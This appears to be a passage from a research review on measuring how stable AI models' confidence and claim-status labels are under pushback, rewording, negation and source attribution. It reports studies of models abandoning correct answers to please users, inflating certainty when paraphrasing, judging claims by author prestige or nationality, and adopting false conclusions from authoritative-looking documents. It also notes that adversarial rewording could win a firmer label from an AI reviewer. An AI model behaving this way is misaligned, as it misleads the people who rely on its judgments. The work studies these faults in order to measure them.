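The flip rate is 22%. Sixteen labels became firmer and six became weaker. If the model makes eight changes without the objection, four in each direction, then the objection adds 12 changes to a firmer label and 2 to a weaker one. After the objection, a reader who relies on the labels would skip checking 14 more claims, including 4 that the model had just graded "low".

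For kappa, a one-step move has a weight of ¼ and a two-step move a weight of 1. The 18 one-step moves and 4 two-step moves therefore have a weighted total of 8.5. If the labels before and after were unrelated, the expected counts, calculated from the row and column totals, would be 46.8 one-step and 16.4 two-step moves, for a weighted total of 28.1. Kappa is therefore 1 − 8.5/28.1, or 0.70.

If the 22 flips were all between neighbouring levels, with half in each direction, kappa would be about 0.80. If all 20 "low" claims and two "medium" ones became "high", kappa would be 0.16. But kappa doesn't show direction either, since swapping the before and after labels, so that 16 become weaker and 6 firmer, leaves it at 0.70. The researcher should therefore report changes to firmer and weaker labels separately.

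Models also differ in how sure they are at the start, so a model that flips less often may only have begun with a larger gap between its own answer and the user's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes this point, sorts questions into five groups by the size of the gap, and compares flip rates within each group. Huang and Zhang sampled 21 first answers to each moral question. A user who was fairly confident of the opposite view had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's own answers were clearly split than on questions where all 21 agreed. There were so many unanimous questions that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that this user moved most.

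### Confidence that stays the same when it should change

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show how easily the usual scores miss a method that gives the same confidence whatever the answer is. They studied confidence in an answer, not the status of a claim, and defined three properties:

- **Robustness:** confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the answer doesn't.
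- **Stability:** confidence is the same for answers that mean the same thing.
- **Sensitivity:** confidence differs between answers that mean different things.

Robustness and stability correspond to keeping a status label under irrelevant changes, and sensitivity to changing it when the claim itself changes.

To measure robustness, Xia and colleagues varied the instructions in ten ways and kept the answers that meant the same as the answer to the default version. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence in those answers, averaged over questions. For stability, they sampled ten answers to a single prompt, grouped them by meaning and applied the same formula to the largest group. Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest:

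sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

D is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. Suppose the largest group has two equivalent answers, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the smallest has one answer, with a confidence of 0.3. D(largest, smallest) is 0.55. D(largest, largest) is 0.05 because it includes each answer's comparison with itself. The question contributes 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

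Xia and colleagues then simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. The harder the question, the less often its answers were right. They compared four ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence based on | Calibration error | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's difficulty only | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
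| Nothing (always 50%) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A random draw, weighted by difficulty | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The difficulty-only method does well on both measures and is perfectly stable, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. A model that labelled claims by topic alone would have the same fault.

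Real methods had a similar weakness. Xia and colleagues tested ten of them on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters, with four sets of factual questions. On two of the sets, SciQ and PopQA, the methods' average scores were 0.89–0.99 for robustness and 0.92–1.00 for stability, but at most 0.25 for sensitivity. Asking models to state their confidence gave sensitivities of only 0.03 and 0.07. On PopQA, stated confidence was very stable (0.98) but badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.61.

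Methods that used the model's answer tended to be more sensitive. One method asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True". It scored 0.18 and 0.25. A method that used only the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer, scored 0.00 but had the best average ranking across all six measures. Larger models did slightly better overall, but not consistently.

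The sensitivity score also has limits. It doesn't take into account which answers are correct, so a method that gives more confidence to wrong answers can score just as well. Random confidence scored 0.18 in the simulation, more than most of the real methods. A score of 1.00 isn't a realistic target either, because two different wrong answers both deserve low confidence. For status labels, a researcher can avoid these problems by changing the claim or its evidence in ways that should make the label firmer or weaker, and counting only label changes in the right direction.

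### Sources of error in pushback tests

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested how eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters respond to pushback. The models answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, and a user then objected in one of four styles, each with five wordings. They reported several problems that could change the test's conclusions.

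Outcomes depended partly on numerical precision, the number of digits the computer keeps in each calculation. Running the same model in either of two 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit changed 10–12% of the outcomes, even though the researchers always took the model's most probable reply. Some effects that researchers look for are smaller than this, so both halves of a comparison should use the same precision.

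A model can also withdraw its answer without giving another. Aamir and Bin Adil found that plain objections caused more flips than emotional ones in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they also counted withdrawn answers as flips, emotional objections caused more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A test of status labels should put "I can't say" in its own category rather than count it as a change to "speculative".

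How often models withdrew their answers depended heavily on how the objection was worded. The original wordings, which asked the model to reconsider, led to withdrawals 0.9% of the time, compared with 25–30% for three of the alternatives. But between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were replies that addressed the objection instead of the question. For example, when a user said that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends. The same researchers had earlier found a large difference between plain and emotional objections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but it disappeared when they used five wordings of each.

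Grading was another source of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the replies, and one of the researchers regraded 200 of them without seeing Haiku's grades. The two grades matched on 81% of those replies. The agreement expected by chance was 35.1%, so unweighted kappa is (0.81 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.351), or 0.707. In the most common type of disagreement (14 cases), Haiku marked an answer wrong and the researcher marked it right, which would tend to inflate the flip rate. If a model ends its reply with one of three fixed labels, a simple program can read the label, so no AI grader is needed.

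Aamir and Bin Adil also compared flips from right to wrong answers with recoveries from wrong to right ones:

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
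| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The ratio fell steadily with size in both families and reached about 1 at 7 to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers had predicted that it would stay above 1 at every size. The recovery rates come from only 120 to 224 replies per model, so the ratios near 1 are uncertain. Even at a ratio of 1, objections can do harm overall, because a model that is mostly right has more right answers to abandon than wrong answers to correct.

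Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B have similar flip rates, but Llama corrects wrong answers about four times as often. Newer models can also differ in whether they give up mostly wrong answers or right ones. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer to an arithmetic question, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, largely because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

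### How well experts agree on evidence grades

Experts often disagree about evidence grades, which limits how closely we can expect a model to match them. Medical reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system with four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials can start at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers then move the grade up or down for reasons such as bias, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates.

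Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had 25 trained people grade the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability between two raters working separately (where 1 is perfect) rose with GRADE from 0.31 to 0.66 among students of research methods and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the group that developed GRADE. Without GRADE, the specialists were no more consistent than the students, which is a good reason to give a model written definitions of the labels before testing it.

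Other studies found much less agreement. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), pairs of experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three medical reviews. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, kappa could not be calculated because one reviewer gave every item the same grade, but the pair agreed on 58% of items. Some reviewers gave "low" to any claim with at least one study behind it and "very low" only to claims with none.

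In Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach to Grading the Strength*, 22 reviewers used a similar US government scheme to grade ten sets of evidence. Their agreement on the overall grade was "slight", which usually means a kappa of 0.20 or less. The journal article on this work, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, reports that reviewers had particular difficulty when they could not combine the results statistically or had to weigh trials together with observational studies. Contested claims often rest on evidence of this kind, so their reference labels are probably less reliable than those of established claims.

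These figures are a benchmark for a model's accuracy but not its stability, because two experts who disagree with each other may each repeat their own grades when they see the same evidence a year later.

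## The same claim in different words

A model needs to give a reworded claim the same label only if the meaning hasn't changed. Some everyday rewordings change the claim, and others change what the user is asking about it.

### What counts as the same claim

"Coffee drinkers live longer" and "coffee lengthens life" are different claims. Studies that follow people for decades could establish the first but leave the second contested, because coffee drinkers may have been richer or healthier to begin with. If a model gives the causal claim the firmer label, it is probably wrong. When one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as well supported. "The drug cuts deaths by a fifth" can't be better established than "the drug cuts deaths". Researchers can still use pairs that differ in meaning to test a model if they count only the label changes that go in the wrong direction.

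A claim and its negation rest on the same evidence, so if one is "contested" or "speculative", the other should get the same label. If a model labels "larger models give in more to pushback" contested and "larger models do not give in more to pushback" speculative, at least one label is wrong. But if a claim is established, the evidence refutes its negation, and none of the three labels fits a refuted claim. A model that has to choose one may pick "speculative", which wrongly suggests that little is known. Tests that use negations should therefore include a label such as "refuted".

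"Is it true that larger models give in more to pushback?" and "Is there evidence that larger models give in more to pushback?" are different questions about the same claim. The right answer to the first is "the results conflict" and to the second is "yes", but both replies should give the claim the same status label. "There is no evidence" needs particular care because it can mean that nobody has looked or that many people have looked and found nothing.

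The question "Why do larger models give way more?" assumes that they do. This wording suggests that the user believes the claim, which is weak evidence for it at best, so a model that regularly gives a firmer label in response is making a mistake. Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how older models respond to such assumptions with UPHILL, a set of 1,945 health claims. They put each claim to the models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article about "the fact that" it was true. ChatGPT agreed with 26% of the false claims when the question was neutral, 32% when the user mentioned having read a study, 52% when the user wanted a report validating the claim and 62% when the user demanded the article. Bing Copilot, which searched the web before answering, rose only from 23% for the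 neutral question to 28% for the demand.

Some of ChatGPT's increase is easier to defend than the rest. A user who mentions a study is reporting evidence, even if the study doesn't exist. A request for an article changes the task, so the model may be following instructions without having changed its judgment of the claim. Neither reason applies to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose agreement with false claims rose from 32% to 53% when users said only that they were "inclined to believe" them.

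### How far paraphrases move an answer

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) found that most paraphrases made little difference. Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence about 24 simulated scenarios, each with three possible states whose correct probabilities were calculable. The study recorded the probability each model gave to each permitted answer, then converted these into probabilities for the states using a correction fitted on other scenarios. When only the wording changed, the result stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. But placing the evidence before the definitions of the states, which adds no information, reduced these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%.

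When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction 95.8% and 100% of the time, so the models weren't simply ignoring their input. But the test was small, and it is easier for an estimate to stay within a margin than for a label to stay the same. If a model gives 51% to one state and 48% to another, a two-point shift is enough to change its top answer.

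Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found more variation. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave all six versions of each question to 34 models. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was usually lower on the paraphrases too, perhaps because the models had seen the original wording in training. Nobody had yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some answers may have changed because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

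Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51. Several of the weakest models had identical scores on almost every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option, whatever the wording.

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to assigning status labels in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* Models judged whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. A language model rewrote the claims in five ways, for instance to correct the grammar, to impress reviewers or to sound more cautious, and made two further versions by inserting a single word. The researchers asked 11 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, for ten verdicts on each version.

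Only three of the 11 models became significantly less accurate under any of these changes. But the cautious rewrites made every model more likely to answer that the evidence supported the claim, by 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points for supported claims and 2.4 to 9.0 points for refuted ones. Some of this increase is warranted, because caution can weaken a claim. For example, one rewrite turned "46.6%" into "approximately 46.6%", which is true in more circumstances. Four researchers who checked 282 of the rewrites judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones didn't (kappa was 0.25, which is low partly because most of the ratings were the same). Their disagreement makes it hard to call a small change in a model's verdict a mistake.

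### A claim and its opposite

If a model gives a claim a 70% probability, it should give the opposite claim 30%. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this with three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They invented 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Each prompt stated a claim ("the token is red"), the probability the model had supposedly given it before, and the probabilities reported by four peers. Some prompts also included a record of what had happened. For the opposite version, they changed the claim to "the token is blue" and subtracted every probability from 1, so both prompts contained the same information.

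If q is the probability the model gives to the claim and q′ the probability it gives to the opposite, the discrepancy is |q + q′ − 1|. Answers of 0.7 and 0.5 have a discrepancy of 0.2. In all three models, the average discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the gap between answers to two paraphrases. The discrepancies were concentrated in some of the pairs. When Qwen3-4B had the record of what happened, the probabilities in 215 of its 288 pairs added up to exactly 1, but the average discrepancy was still 0.17, so the other 73 pairs must have had an average discrepancy of about two-thirds.

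Qwen3-4B also failed on 48 real claims from fact-checkers. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.19 on average instead of 1. The average total was 1.35 for claims the fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. Some of the negations also changed the claim's tense or strength, so the invented situations are the cleaner test.

Averaging the two answers, as (q + 1 − q′)/2, makes them consistent but not necessarily accurate. For example, answers of 0.7 for the claim and 0.5 for its opposite become 0.6 and 0.4. When Imel and Qi fed the averaged answers back into a simulated group for five rounds, the final result beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

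### Why the results differ

Testing a model on paraphrases of a claim can miss a bias that testing it on the claim's negation would reveal. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the probability of every claim it is shown. A claim that should get 0.6 gets 0.7 in every paraphrase, so the model looks stable. The negation should get 0.4 but gets 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. A paraphrase test of status labels could similarly miss a general bias towards "established".

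The number of wordings tested also affects how often a change of answer shows up. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to 95% of wordings, independently for each one. Its answers to two wordings will then differ about 10% of the time, but its answers to all six wordings will match on only about 74% of questions. The 15–30% that Lunardi and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a much lower flip rate between any two wordings. Their average also includes some very weak models, and most of their questions test knowledge or common sense, whereas Dixon put the relevant evidence in the prompt.

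Ordinary rewording is a milder test than a deliberate search for wording that changes the model's answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), rephrasing the confidence question and asking for a percentage changed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by less than 10 points in four of five models. The gap was 60–78 points, so the models were consistently overconfident. By contrast, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that deliberate edits to a prompt can substantially alter stated confidence, even when they are meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, and that most defences don't help. The same may be true of status labels. If so, an author who can try many wordings on an AI reviewer might find one that gets a firmer label.

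### Whether "probably" keeps one meaning

Many models express uncertainty with words such as "probably" or "fairly certain" instead of a fixed label. A reader could still learn what "probably" means in a particular model's answers if the model used the word consistently.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, defined the meaning of a marker such as "fairly certain" as the model's accuracy when using it. If a model is right on 80% of the questions it answers with "fairly certain", then "fairly certain" means 80%. They measured this for seven models on seven sets of questions. The percentages were off by an average of 8 points on new questions from the same set and 18 points on questions from other sets. The order of the markers by accuracy hardly carried over between sets, with an average correlation of 0.21.

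Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the markers with how consistently a model answered. They asked each question repeatedly and measured the model's confidence in its original answer as the share of new answers that didn't contradict it. Across 13 models and 11 question sets, the meaning of a marker was again less stable between sets than within them. The order of the markers looked much steadier, with correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the models.

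But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the markers. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.46 to 0.18, not far from the 0.11 that Liu and colleagues had reported for the same model. So for most models, readers can learn something from whether the model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses.

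These words express confidence in an answer, and the models chose them freely, so a status label with a written definition may be more consistent. But answers with a given marker tended to be more accurate when the model was more accurate on the whole set of questions, and status labels could shift in a similar way. A model might call a claim "established" in a thinly studied field on evidence that it would label only "contested" in a well-studied one.

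Letting a model choose its own words can also make its labels look less stable than they are. In an example of Dixon's, a rewording lowers the probability of "urgent review" from 45% to 20% and raises that of "immediate escalation" from 15% to 40%. The most probable phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their total stays at 60%. Researchers should therefore group synonyms before counting flips.

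### When the model does the rewording

A model that writes a review usually restates claims in its own words, and may make them sound more certain than the original did. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They had five models paraphrase 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models also rewrote the findings as news and the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version was more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgements matched the average of 129 human raters better than a typical rater's did, though the raters often disagreed.

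Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Rewriting the findings as news changed the certainty of up to 75%, compared with 24% in news reports of the same findings by people, who weren't given the same instructions. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B did each about equally often on the scientific findings. Larger models also changed certainty. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 56% of findings, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

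Repeated paraphrasing made the distortion worse in the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's confidence that a claim was true and whether it strengthened or weakened the claim.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of changed paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The last instruction made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removes the overall bias but does little to help someone reading a single distorted sentence.

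If a model changes "may cause" to "causes" and then labels its own sentence, the label can fit the new claim but not the one in the source. Paraphrase tests can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues and Lunardi and colleagues both used language models to write their paraphrases, and a researcher who tests status labels this way may accidentally strengthen the claims.

### Labels in an agent's memory

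Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, often compress their notes to save space, and this can remove a warning that a claim is only a rumour. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a note's format affects this loss. Kwon wrote 60 claims, each with a source and a degree of certainty. One version put these details in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines headed SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model then compressed eight notes, including the one under test, to a total of 25 or 12 words. A separate model call, given only the compressed notes, judged whether the claim was stated as fact, qualified or missing.

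Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30.3% of the notes with labelled lines and 14.4% of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing Haiku on them, and the difference was again about 16 percentage points. An earlier test with only ten claims had found no clear effect.

With a limit of 25 words, this is what happened to the claims in Haiku's notes:

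| Original format | Kept with qualification | Kept as plain fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Brackets | 21% | 28% | 52% |

The middle column matters most to someone relying on the notes because a rumour stored as a fact, unlike a dropped claim, can mislead them.

The headings added 9.7 points for Haiku and 12.8 for Sonnet over the same lines without headings. Making the bracketed note longer didn't help either model. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences helped Haiku considerably but made almost no difference to Sonnet, so the best format may depend on the model. Labelled lines had only a small advantage when the model had more room. The certainty field recorded how firmly a source had asserted a claim, which is narrower than the claim's status in its field.

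Three of the six claims on which labelled lines did worst had sources that disagreed, and such claims are among those that most need a status label. In one, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin as the owner. A single SOURCE line had to hold both, so the disagreement ended up back in the kind of clause that compression tends to remove. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source, but has not tested this.

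## The same claim credited to different authors

An attribution test compares prompts that differ only in the line naming the source. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) compared only prompts that were identical, byte for byte, after they deleted the source line.

The baseline is a blind condition, in which the prompt names no source. The difference between the blind and named conditions combines the effect of naming any author with the effect of naming that particular author. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), crediting answers to named people lowered AI judges' ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and labelling those people as authorities lowered the ratings by only another 0.03 to 0.04. A test therefore also needs a condition that credits the claim to a neutral author, such as "a person".

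Removing authors' names doesn't hide who wrote a text if the model recognises it. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, removed the names from ten published papers, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still identified who wrote six of them. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Tests of status labels have the same problem with well-known claims, which the model may recognise whichever author is named.

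### Authors with a nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models for "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, from pandemic lockdowns to Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral's large model. Each wrote 50 paragraphs per topic, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings. One condition was blind, with no source named. The other nine added a phrase crediting the text to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

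When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Crediting the text to an unnamed language model changed a model's average agreement by less than one point out of 100. When the text was credited to "a person from China", Deepseek's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall. On international politics, Deepseek's agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22 and o3-mini's by 2.64.

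Deepseek scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China, with the explanation that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of universal healthcare at 95%, but at 0% when the author was American, because it did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the scores reflected how likely the named author was to hold the view. That has little to do with whether the view is right. If anything, people deserve slightly more credence when they say the opposite of what their government or employer would like.

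These statements are opinions, and asking about agreement is vaguer than asking how well the evidence supports a claim, so the effect sizes may differ for status labels. The researchers advise running the same question with and without a source and treating a changed result as a likely bias, according to idw, a German science news service. This test works for a source's nationality, but it is too strict when the source's track record is relevant to the claim.

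### AI reviewers that see the affiliation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, studied a task closer to status labelling. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, split equally among the decision categories from rejection to oral presentation. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored each paper from 0 to 10. The researchers then added one sentence attributing the paper to either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution.

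On average, the prestigious label raised scores by 0.25 points and the other label lowered them by 0.72. The drop was larger with Gemini 2.5 (0.85 points) than with GPT 5.1 (0.59). The effect appeared in papers of every quality, including those the conference had chosen for oral presentation.

Wang and colleagues also tested other changes on the same papers, so the effects can be roughly compared. Rewriting the main claims in cautious language lowered the score by 0.39 points, and a confident rebuttal with no new evidence raised it by 0.53. The low-prestige label had the largest effect of the three, even though an affiliation, unlike a cautious rewrite, can't change what a paper claims.

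Howell and colleagues found much smaller effects using real universities. They invented 40 author names and paired each with Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. GPT-4o-mini then acted as editor and reviewer for the ten papers, giving 402,500 responses to five prompts. As reviewer, it recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when an author was named, a large change given the overall rate of 6.7%. But the blind condition, which named no author, had 500 responses per prompt, so the difference amounts to eight or nine rejections.

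A less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 0.5 points compared with Harvard or Stanford, which was barely significant (p = 0.045). It also lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The drop in the editor's scores remained significant in all three fields of science after correction for the number of tests, but the broad effects on rejection were not robust. A less prestigious university also raised the rejection rate by 1.6 points more for women than for men, and this narrower effect remained significant after correction.

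On these figures, an author from a less prestigious university did better than an anonymous one, whereas Wang and colleagues' low-prestige label did worse than no label. The wording may explain part of this difference. "Lesser-known institution" explicitly describes the affiliation as unimpressive, while the model has to infer that from "Bridgewater State University". Howell and colleagues also used papers that a leading journal had already accepted, so few were close to rejection, and they tested only one model.

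### What a status label would inherit

A shift in a claim's score changes its label only if the score is near a cut-off. Suppose a model scores the support for claims from 0 to 10, with scores spread evenly and two cut-offs separating the three labels. Lowering every score by 0.72 would change about 14% of the labels, and raising every score by 0.25 would change 5%. A shift of 1% of the scale, closer to what Howell and colleagues found, would change 2%. Real scores tend to bunch together, and if they bunch near a cut-off, many more labels would change.

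The larger number isn't necessarily the more harmful one, because the 14% would get weaker labels and the 5% firmer ones.

A model that labels the claims in its own review also has information about who wrote them. Satla and Nagaraj found that 40 model versions rated the same answer an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt credited it to the model itself instead of another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found increases of 0.29 to 0.57 points in the same comparison, regardless of who had actually written the text. But three of the four models Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with statements credited to them than with anonymous ones.

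Source effects can be larger when a model is gathering claims instead of reviewing a complete paper. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents adopted a misleading document's false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the source had high authority, 57.7% when it had medium authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. The document's format mattered more, with rates of 61.0% for papers and 37.5% for posts. An agent like this could label a false claim "established" because the document containing it looked like a journal article.

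Author labels also affect people's judgments. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 on average when the comments were labelled as human-written and 2.35 when they had no label. The label made no difference to their ratings of sound comments.

### The same wrong answer from a user, an expert and a tool

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared many more kinds of source, using factual questions. They gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the ones that each model answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence credited this answer to one of these sources:

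- the user ("I believe the answer is...")
- a neutral third party, such as a friend
- an expert, such as a professor of the subject
- a textbook or other reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

All of these sources led models to adopt some wrong answers. Experts and reference works did so far more often than users, and users somewhat more often than neutral third parties, as in the BASIL experiment. The lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user merely reported what the tool had returned.

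The researchers then described an otherwise unidentified source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and another source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often adopted the answer endorsed by the source that seemed more trustworthy.

A model might still agree with users to please them. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, the score depended only on being correct. The user's wrong belief shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. Trying to please the reader therefore seems to explain little of the effect. Training on human approval could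 still have caused it by teaching models to agree regardless of who is reading.

Some of this yielding is reasonable even though the suggested answer was always wrong. Suppose a model gives option A 90% and option B 5%, so the odds are 18 to 1 for A, and a source says B. Suppose also that B is a tempting mistake, so when A is right and the source errs, it picks B half the time. If the source is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 1 to 1, and following it is defensible. If it is right half the time, they fall to 9 to 1. If it is right only 20% of the time, following it is not defensible, because it says B more often when A is true than when B is, and the odds for A rise to 36 to 1.

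### Models that resist users also resist experts

A model that resists users can also reject correct information from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong, with the user or a reliable source supplying the right answer, until these made up half of the test. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most of what reliable sources told it, including corrections. A model that judges sources well should side with the reliable source much more often than with the user, but the gap was only 6 points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

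The two models may differ only because Opus 5 is surer of its first answers, but the same link appeared within single models. Instructing models to resist the user's opinion also made them less willing to accept a reliable source, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models.

To find out whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, the researchers removed some of the weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss ℓ, which is higher when a response is less likely, by approximately −w ∂ℓ/∂w. They averaged this estimate over 512 sycophantic responses to find the weights that supported those responses most. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the top 1,000 of the remaining billions to zero.

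In Llama, removing the chosen weights reduced the share of answers that a user could overturn from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions, while general abilities stayed about the same. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left the share at 57.4%. But Llama became less responsive to good corrections. When it was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, its shift towards that answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86 in log odds. In Qwen, the shift fell from 24.86 to 18.72. None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source.

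The researchers also chose weights using only examples in which the model followed outside sources. About a third of these were also sycophancy weights, whereas repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples recovered 70–85% of the sycophancy weights. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights in these small models. It is unknown whether this is also true of leading models.

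### Sensible use of sources or misplaced deference

Shapira and colleagues' results mostly fit the view that models use sources sensibly. The sources in their study gave an answer without reasons, so a model could judge the answer only by its own knowledge and the source's reliability. The models generally gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable.

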